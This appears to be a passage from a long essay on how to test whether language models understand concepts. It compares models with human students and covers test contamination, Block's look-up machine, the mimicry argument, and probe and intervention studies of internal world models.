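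Their reasoning begins with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will define it wrongly and write bad ones. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so a few good questions can catch them all. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant definition or example into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a human might have:

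if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets all of S right must therefore have the correct interpretation, but this holds only for human interpretations. A model might have an interpretation that agrees with f* on S and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

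This claim is stronger than their argument supports. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person ever would, such as thinking that every line must name a colour, and the exam would still reveal the mistake if the model included that rule in its definition. The exam is valid as long as every misunderstanding a model might have leads to a wrong answer somewhere in S. This condition is weaker, but it still has to be checked separately for models.

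Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they had defined a concept correctly, they had to use it in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1 | About 28% |
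| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In another test, models produced examples and then judged them in a separate conversation. On average, their judgments contradicted their earlier answers about 11% of the time. The figure was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. These models are now old, and their failure rates may not apply to current ones.

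The experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. So their claim that humans don't fail in this way is untested, and there is good evidence that people can also say the right words without being able to apply them.

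### Correct words without understanding in people

Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier research by Lupyan, which found that people often mistake 798 for an odd number even though they can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones. This is probably a slip caused by the odd digits at the front, and most people would notice the mistake if they looked again.

Physics students provide a more serious example. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test published in 1992 by David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer, consists of questions about everyday situations and requires no calculation. One question is whether a large truck or a small car exerts the greater force on the other when they collide. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but students who can recite the law often choose the truck.

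In 1998, Richard Hake compared the results of about 6,500 students on 62 introductory physics courses, using the share of the possible improvement that each class achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The scores here are class averages in per cent. The 14 courses taught in the traditional way had an average gain of 0.23. With that gain, a class that started at 45% would have finished at about 58% after a whole course on the relevant laws. Courses with more discussion and immediate feedback had an average gain of 0.48.

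People tend to overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles, which is called the "illusion of explanatory depth". In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to write a full explanation. This is weaker evidence that people can say the right words without understanding them, because many of these people didn't have the right words either.

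This evidence shows that a good definition is not enough to establish understanding in people either, which is why a physics teacher also sets problems. It doesn't show that the gap between defining and applying is as large in people as it was in the seven models. Measuring that would require giving both the same definitions and tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder test, which required correct answers about examples as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This is stronger evidence that those models lack understanding than their failures after a correct definition alone.

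### Getting it right every time

Newer models still make surprising mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from 2026 on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and those in each group tested the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions.

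The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted a group of four versions as solved only if a model answered each version correctly four times. By this measure, the five models solved 86% of the groups on average.

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 answers is enough to fail. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time:

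0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The best models did much better than this because their errors were concentrated on a small number of questions.

Four people each answered only one question from each group, once, so they did not have to meet the same standard. They were right 90.8% of the time after Kelly and colleagues removed questions that fewer than three of the four could answer, and 80.3% of the time before. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and errors were spread at random, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people's errors also tend to be concentrated on certain questions, but nobody measured it. The 86% therefore can't show that the best models are less consistent than people.

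Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 may be sensible for a model that will process thousands of invoices unsupervised. But it would be an unfair test of understanding unless people who understand can also pass it.

We can learn more about understanding from the pattern of errors than from the 86%. A model that couldn't count objects at all should fail most of the counting questions in a group. But in most groups where one of the 12 best models made any errors, it only ever got one version wrong. Several models often failed the same version, which suggests that something in that picture or wording caused the errors. Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. In about 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead or accepted a false assumption, as with the surgeon riddle. People did this too, and three out of four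 named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

Models did best on mathematics and manipulating symbols and worst on questions about images, while the reverse was true of people. Mancoridis and colleagues are therefore right that we can't assume models will fail where people do, and an exam that concentrates on common human mistakes could miss a model's weak points.

People also give inconsistent answers. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about their values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. But consistent answers can be wrong. In the experiment that Bombach and colleagues analysed, 100 people solved the same 64 logic problems twice, a week apart. Each person's answers, including the mistakes, tended to follow a stable pattern.

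### Telling a lapse from a lack

A lapse is an error made by someone who has the relevant understanding but fails to use it. A lack is the absence of that understanding. An examiner can apply the same rule to people and models:

To tell whether an error is a lapse or a lack of the capacity being tested, an evaluator can identify a possible cause outside that capacity, remove it without giving away the answer, and ask several new questions that need the same capacity. The error counts as a lapse if it mostly disappears, and as a lack of the capacity if it keeps returning after the evaluator has removed the plausible outside causes.

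Sometimes a candidate succeeds only with a reminder. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they know about other minds only when a question looks like a theory-of-mind test. If so, the examiner can credit the model with the capacity but should add that the model does not reliably use it unprompted. The same judgment would apply to a student who uses Newton's laws only in physics lessons.

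GPT-4 made an error that counts as a lapse under this rule. In one of Strachan and colleagues' stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say. The expected answer is no. GPT-4 may have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, or it may have been too cautious to commit itself. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, which GPT-4 could answer without being certain. It gave the right answer for every story of this kind. The new wording did not give the answer away, because guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

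LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, but follow-up tests with different wording suggested that it did so only because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

A student might recite Newton's third law but say that in a collision, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes on the truck. The student may have confused force with damage, since the car is damaged more. The examiner can remove this source of confusion by asking about two skaters, one much heavier than the other, who push off from each other without getting hurt. The examiner could also ask about two magnets of different sizes, or the Earth and the Moon. If the student keeps saying that the larger one exerts the greater force, the examiner should conclude that the student does not understand the third law.

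## Checking whether answers are memorised or imitated

A student who answers every question correctly leaves the examiner no error to investigate, such as a repeated claim that the larger object exerts the greater force. That student may have heard the questions from a friend who sat the exam the day before. Similarly, a language model's training text may have included the questions and their answers. The examiner needs some idea of where the answers came from before giving either the student or the model credit for a good score.

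### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that always replies sensibly but understands nothing. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the tester answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

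People can do the same thing on a small scale. Someone who knows only English could memorise replies in Chinese. Block also imagines a man called Jones who seems to be a genius when he plays chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Block's principle is that the more a performance merely echoes someone else's intelligence, the less evidence it gives of the performer's own, whether the performer is Jones or the machine.

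Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, does not count as intelligence. He accepts that intelligent beings could think differently from us. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because they processed information very differently.

The machine would have to be absurdly large. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

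(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A smaller machine would store just one reply to anything the tester might type at each point in the conversation. The tester types half of the 100 sentences, so the machine would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a concept.

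*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A tester could find limits in that behaviour, since the machine could not discuss this morning's news and would run out of replies after an hour. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe knew no news either, and that people also stop replying when they die. Whichever view of intelligence is right, a candidate who relies on stored answers will, like LOOK-UP, fail on questions outside the store.

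Block also describes a machine that someone might really build. It would combine a small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed a sentence containing "father", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. The program had about 200 lines, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Combining memory with tricks is a more realistic worry than the full machine, because a candidate can answer some questions from memory and handle the rest some other way.

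### How much a model can store

Gilestro uses a model's size to show that it cannot contain all of its training text. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes. He estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, about 30 to 100 times the size of the model. Ordinary compression programs can shrink English text several times over, but not 30 times, so the model must have kept some of the regularities in the text and lost much of the detail.

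Exploiting regularities is not by itself evidence of understanding. Gilestro points out that a compression program does this too, without understanding anything. He also accepts that models memorise particular test questions, rare facts and certain passages.

The size argument therefore helps little with the tides. A 100-word explanation takes up about 600 bytes, so 140 gigabytes would hold more than 200 million of them. A model could easily have memorised the standard explanation of the tides, just as someone who has forgotten most of what they have read may still know a few poems by heart.

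A candidate who recites a memorised explanation may also understand it, but the examiner learns little either way from the recital. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that those who say a model "only memorises" often give no evidence of how much it relies on memory. They add that people also use memory in tasks meant to test reasoning.

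### Checks for contamination

AI researchers use "contamination" to mean that a model's training text included test questions or close variants of them. Most checks for contamination have a counterpart for a student who may have crammed.

| Check | For a model | For a student | What success does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the source | Search the training text for the questions | Find out which past papers the student has seen | A source that the search missed |
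| Ask new questions | Write them after training has ended | Write them on the morning of the exam | Close resemblance to old questions |
| Alter old questions | Change a detail that changes the answer | Do the same | Familiarity with this kind of alteration |
| Verify the reasoning | Have a computer check each step of a proof | Do the same, or ask a mathematician | A correct proof copied from elsewhere |

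Outsiders often can't do this search because, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, developers usually keep their training data private. Test writers can make checking easier by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in the file that contains their questions. If a model can complete the sequence, it was almost certainly trained on the file. If it can't, it may still have been trained on copies of the questions that lack the sequence.

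Grzankowski and colleagues call new questions the gold standard, but they think it is hard to say how new a question has to be. A false-belief story with different names is hardly new, and one about a different situation is newer but may follow the same plan. People's scores also depend on whether they have met similar problems before, so a rule that excluded everything familiar would invalidate most exams. For the tides, a sensible requirement is that nobody could get the right answer by repeating an old one. The question about a second Moon meets this requirement if the training text never discussed two moons, but not if a popular website did.

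Altered questions can mislead if the alteration also makes them harder. The examiner can measure this by giving both versions to students who have seen neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 95% on a set of published questions and 70% on altered ones, while the students score 80% and 75%:

(95 − 70) − (80 − 75) = 20

The altered questions were slightly harder, but that accounts for only 5 of the 25 points the model lost. Losing the other 20 suggests that it had memorised some of the originals. But memory of the originals does not explain how it got 70% of the altered questions right, so the examiner should not dismiss the model altogether. The examiner should reach the same conclusion about a student with the same four results.

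Gilestro distinguishes checks like these from blanket dismissal, which means attributing every success to contamination without saying what would count against that explanation. He points out that mathematicians learn to solve problems by working through similar ones, and nobody holds this against them. It is still reasonable to ask how much of a performance comes from overlap with the training data.

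### Answers that nobody had written down

Contamination is least plausible when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Gilestro describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues gave 700 open conjectures to a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. The conjectures came from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced five apparently new solutions that mathematicians judged correct. A problem can stay listed as open because nobody has noticed an old solution, so Feng and colleagues also searched the agent's written reasoning for signs of what they called "subconscious plagiarism".

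In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved a much more famous problem by refuting the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true. The formula contains n variables, each of which is either true or false. It consists of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and all of the clauses must hold at once. Trying every combination of values can take 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time:

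2ᶜⁿ

A better algorithm might make c smaller, but according to the hypothesis it could never bring c down to zero. In the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, the main term is 2 raised to an exponent of at most some constant times:

n × log log n / √(log n)

This divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows. So for any proposed value of c, the algorithm takes less time than 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough.

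OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, though with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

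A Lean proof shows that the argument is not just fluent nonsense, which models can also produce. It doesn't show where the argument came from, because a proof copied from a textbook would also pass. In this case there was no proof to copy. Researchers had been assuming the hypothesis to derive other results, so a system that only repeated the literature would have kept assuming it.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Even if each attempt took only 1,000 tokens, the model could have made at most 14,000 attempts. That is far too few to find a proof by blind guessing, so the model must have had some way of telling promising ideas from unpromising ones.

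The two companies' results also raise the question of whether each model found the idea independently, as in human priority disputes. When Newton and Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus, historians compared their dated manuscripts and concluded that each had found it independently. Anthropic dates its model's discovery to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the model could not have taken the idea from the published paper. If someone had leaked the idea to one of the models, its success would have been weaker evidence of ability, as Jones's copied moves were. But priority is a separate question from understanding, because a mathematician who learns a proof from a rival may come to understand it as well as the rival does.

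Producing a correct proof does not guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls his first term as a graduate student in 1985, when his adviser asked him to read the manuscript of a difficult new result. After many hours, he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

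Fortnow had been checking a proof, which is easier than finding one. Finding a proof requires working out which known facts are relevant and how to combine them, which is close to the ability that Hills calls cognitive control. The refutation is therefore much better evidence of understanding than a recited proof. An examiner who wanted more could ask the model what Fortnow's adviser asked him, and then ask something the paper doesn't answer. For example, Szeider worked out the size of problem at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it is useless in practice. A model or mathematician who could work this out from the proof would show a good grasp of how the algorithm behaves. Szeider has now published the answer, so the question will be a poor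 test for any model trained later.

### Systems trained to show the signs

Contamination concerns particular answers, but the strongest evidential argument for treating models differently from people is about how models acquired their behaviour in general. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes all the usual signs that the writer feels, thinks or understands something. A system that learns to write as people do will show these signs whether or not it has the feelings, thoughts or understanding they normally indicate.

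The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, discussing sentience (the capacity to feel), call this the gaming problem. If scientists look for behaviour that usually indicates pain, a model trained on many descriptions of that behaviour can meet the criteria without feeling anything. Palminteri and Wu compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

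Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober's mimicry argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In people, certain outward features, such as fluent talk about feelings, go together with consciousness.
2. Designers gave a machine these features because people respond to them.
3. This explains why the machine has the features, whether or not it is conscious.
4. The features are therefore not good evidence that it is conscious, and anyone who thinks it is needs other evidence.

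Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that the machine lacks consciousness, but they would presume that an alien with equally sophisticated behaviour was conscious, because nobody had designed it to resemble us. Gilestro tests a similar intuition by imagining that one of today's models, with the same behaviour and internal workings, had arrived on a probe from another civilisation. He expects that many people would be readier to call it intelligent. He accepts that a system's origin is evidence, but thinks it should count for less as other evidence accumulates. However, a machine that arrived speaking perfect English would presumably have learned it from us, which complicates the example.

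This asymmetry is fair because it depends on how a candidate came to show the signs, which can also matter when the candidate is a person. A coach may teach job applicants to nod, pause and say "that's a great question". An interviewer who knows about the coaching should give these signs less weight. In likelihood-ratio terms, coaching raises the probability of the signs in applicants who lack the quality they are supposed to indicate.

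The argument carries over from consciousness to understanding only if someone can show the signs of understanding without having it. Before he introduced his machine, Block noted that it is easy to imagine an actor who perfectly pretends to be in pain, but hard to see how anyone unintelligent could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. The same is true of many narrower abilities. Someone who imitates a French speaker well enough to answer any question in French can speak French, and someone who imitates an accountant and gets every client's tax right is doing accountancy, whatever their motives.

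Block's answer was that a machine could pretend by looking everything up, so it could imitate an ability it lacks if someone had stored the answers in advance. Nobody has stored answers to new questions about the tides. A model that correctly works out what a second Moon would do to the tides has used the ability the examiner was testing, even if it learned to do so by imitating physicists. It would also be difficult to get many such questions right without some internal representation of how the tides depend on the Moon. If understanding requires awareness, as Penrose holds, the mimicry argument applies in full, since correct answers about moons are little evidence of awareness.

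The argument also applies to anything that accompanies understanding. Students who understand something often sound confident, use technical terms correctly and say "in other words" before putting a point more simply. A model can pick up these habits from its training text, and training on people's preferences may strengthen them, because people tend to prefer answers that sound as if the writer understands. Automatic rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming don't favour a confident tone. The examiner should give little weight to how a model's explanation sounds and much more to whether its answers to new questions are right. The same applies to marking students, especially those whose school has trained them to sound like experts.

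### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people dismiss a model's apparent understanding because it only predicts the next word, without considering any particular answer. Hussain and colleagues call this "Justaism", a term they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because it treats a model as "just" something simple. The implied argument is that next-word prediction already explains everything a model writes, so we have no reason to attribute understanding to it. Vannacci argued this way in appealing to the models' known operating principle.

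Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an argument to succeed. Accepting one explanation must mean rejecting the other, and the explanation that doesn't involve understanding must be the better one.

A lower-level description of a system is often compatible with saying that the system understands. As the reply to Vannacci showed, describing the signals between a person's neurons does not rule out saying that the person understood something. A critic who says that a model is only multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers it uses to process text, has to explain why this kind of description rules out understanding in a model but not in a person.

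Nor does a training objective tell us what a system has learned to do in order to meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a task in arithmetic, and that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a task in logic. Now consider this sentence:

> If the Moon were three times as far away, the tides it raised would be one ___ as high.

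Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "If the Moon were three times as far away, the tides it raises would be one". The next word is "twenty-seventh", because the height of the tides falls with the cube of the distance. A model could remember the word if it had read the sentence before. If it reliably completes such sentences for distances it has never met, it must have some way of working out the cube. "Predicting the next word" describes the task without explaining how the model does it.

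Like Keller and Eisenmann, Hussain and colleagues compare training with evolution. By the critics' reasoning, they argue, humans would be "just next-child producers". They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text and may have encouraged thinking more. They add that, according to some prominent theories, prediction is also the brain's basic task. If one of those theories were true and a simple predictive objective ruled out thinking, people could not think either.

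The explanations sometimes do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model says it feels sad. To say so, the model needs only the words, which were in its training text. The mimicry argument was designed for this type of case.

When the two explanations do compete, critics usually prefer the one without understanding because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity settles the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good, and here they are not. Whether a model says that a second Moon would double the tides or make them disappear, we can explain the answer by saying that it was predicting the next word. Because that explanation fits every possible answer, it gives us no reason to expect one rather than another. The claim that the model understands the tides leads us to expect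 "double".

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that next-word prediction gives us reason to expect a model to fail on altered versions of familiar questions only if we also assume that the model has learned nothing but superficial patterns. A system trained to predict words could have learned either such patterns or something more general.

The further assumption that the model is repeating explanations it has read is a much better alternative to understanding than next-word prediction is, because an examiner can test it. It would explain a good answer about ordinary tides without any understanding, but it leads us to expect a poor answer about tides with a second Moon. The examiner can test the same explanation of a student's answers in the same way. If the model answers the new question correctly, a critic can suppose that the training text also discussed two moons, and this may be true.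 But a critic who has to suppose the same about each further question is gradually treating the model as Block's machine, which stores all its answers in advance and would not fit into 140 gigabytes.

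## Using evidence about internal mechanisms

An examiner could look inside a model for stored answers instead of asking it more and more questions about imaginary moons. Researchers can record every number a model computes, change any of those numbers and run the model again, which nobody can do with a student's brain. Working out what the numbers do is much harder. On a model-based account of understanding, the findings are direct evidence of whether a system understands, just as having a formula rather than a table distinguishes EQUATION from LOOK-UP. On an ability-based account, they are only indirect evidence, though they may help predict which new questions the system will get right.

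### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off a model's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a model trained on a board game keeps track of whether a certain square is occupied. The usual procedure, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, goes like this:

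1. Run the model on many games. Each time, record the activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers x, and note whether the square was really occupied.
2. Train the probe to separate the two groups. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in x. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant b. The total is w · x + b.
3. Read a positive total as "occupied" and a negative one as "empty".
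4. Test the probe on new games.

If the probe does well, the model's activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. With a good enough instrument, someone could read the words of a physics textbook off the retina of a student looking at the page, whether or not the student understood them.

Even a network that has learned nothing can partly pass such a test. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a model trained on routes through Manhattan. They could predict the latitude and longitude of street corners from its internal activity, accounting for 98.8% of the variation. They could still account for about 53% using a network of the same design with random parameters, presumably because random calculations scramble the information in the input without destroying all of it.

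To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the relevant internal activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the internal activity for Texas with the activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state on the way to the capital, rather than just recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. A careful experiment also includes random changes of similar size, since almost any large disturbance will change an answer somehow.

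Interventions have limits too. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find what looks like a mechanism in a large network even if it contributes little to what the network does. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that people took hours to interpret its output for a few dozen words.

Neuroscientists use similar methods on people. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a linear probe is essentially the technique used to decode brain scans, except that each measurement in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Interventions are much rarer in people, because they usually require a patient who already has electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through a face-responsive area in one such patient's brain. The patient reported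 that Parvizi's face had turned into someone else's.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how it is connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what is connected, and they think researchers have found mechanisms for all three in language models.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both photographs and descriptions in several languages. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the pattern affects the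 model's answers.

Some human neurons behave similarly. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. They did not stimulate the neuron to see what the patient would say, so in this respect the evidence about the model is stronger.

State-of-the-world understanding involves connecting concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. The best evidence of such tracking comes from a model that plays Othello.

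Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues used only examples to train a very small model to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. At first the model memorised the examples and did badly on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

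The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it rotated by one and then by the other, and gave every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k is a speed of rotation. The cosine is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. At low speeds, the answers next to it score almost as well, while at high speeds some distant answers do. Adding the scores removes both problems. The trained model used five speeds, but two are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71:

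| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the model has never seen. The researchers switched off different parts of the model during training and found that the method had formed before the test scores rose sharply, but leftover memorised answers had interfered with it until then. An examiner who saw only the scores would have failed the model when it already contained a working general method.

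The model did only this one kind of sum, so it shows what training can produce but not what a large language model usually contains. It also doesn't count against Penrose's view, because rotating numbers is not evidence of awareness.

### A board inside an Othello model

In Othello, a player flips any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves. Although its training included neither the board nor the rules, the model almost always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening left out of its training.

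Beckmann and Queloz explain how the evidence for an internal board built up. Li's group first used linear probes to look for black and white discs, with poor results. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but a complex probe might be computing the board from activity that only records the moves. Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes could read every square almost perfectly. When either group changed the model's internal state for a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

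This result would be hard to explain if the model were only repeating familiar sequences of moves. But the model also used a collection of shortcuts alongside its faithful representation of the board. Nanda's group noticed that the model seemed to rely on this representation less in the last few moves of a game, and another group found many narrow rules, including one that applied only when someone played on square A4 and certain neighbouring squares were occupied.

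### Impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences of turns from taxi rides in Manhattan. The best model chose a legal turn more than 99% of the time, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Its routes also got much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced it to take detours. To check that occasional mistakes had not caused the strange map, they added random errors to correct routes and compared the results. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

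Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same model and found a good map. From the model's internal state, they could tell which intersection the taxi had reached with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To check whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at one, they changed the model's internal record of its position to the other. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then made the turn that would be right from the new position. It never made that turn without the change, and made it 8% of the time with random intersections.

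Researchers traced the model's mistakes to errors in tracking its position. The model has to represent 4,516 intersections using 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On average, the angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is about 48 degrees, so fully activating one also activates the other to about two-thirds of that strength (cos 48° ≈ 0.67). This is usually harmless because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns. But after many moves, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it.

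If this explanation is right, strengthening the model's internal representation of its correct position should help. When the researchers did this after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, the share that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter still failed, so losing track of its position cannot be the model's only problem.

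The model with the good map was trained on random walks through the city. For a model trained only on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify just 12.7% of intersections, and it failed every detour test. The original conclusion may well be right about that model, though a low score could also mean it has a map it rarely activates. A commuter who always takes the fastest route also learns less of a city than someone who wanders around it.

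A map drawn from people's answers would look odd too. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people usually place San Diego west of Reno, although it is further east. They seem to reason from the fact that California is west of Nevada. In 1983, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge to estimate the angles at which pairs of streets met. The residents remembered the corners as closer to right angles than they were, so their estimates for three streets that formed a triangle added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map. We wouldn't conclude from these errors that the residents know nothing about where the streets go.

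The human brain also seems to use map-like codes for things other than places. As a rat crosses a room, its grid cells fire at points in a regular triangular pattern. In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens taught people about cartoon birds with different neck and leg lengths. While people imagined a bird changing shape, scans showed a signal that varied with the direction of the change, repeating every 60 degrees, as it would if grid cells were mapping a "space" of birds. Like the probe results for models, this is evidence of structure. Unlike Beckmann and colleagues with the taxi, the experimenters could not move someone's position in bird space and see whether their answers changed.

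### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. Their model predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then gave it a little information about the forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical one instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

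Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the model's design was largely to blame. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with no built-in indication that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. Training only partly made up for this. When Liu and colleagues decoded the model's positions, a circular orbit came out as blurred clouds of points. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so a model that represents distance only roughly can hardly get the force right.

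They trained new models on continuous coordinates and added noise to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many earlier positions a model could use. Newton's laws make two enough if they are close together in time:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

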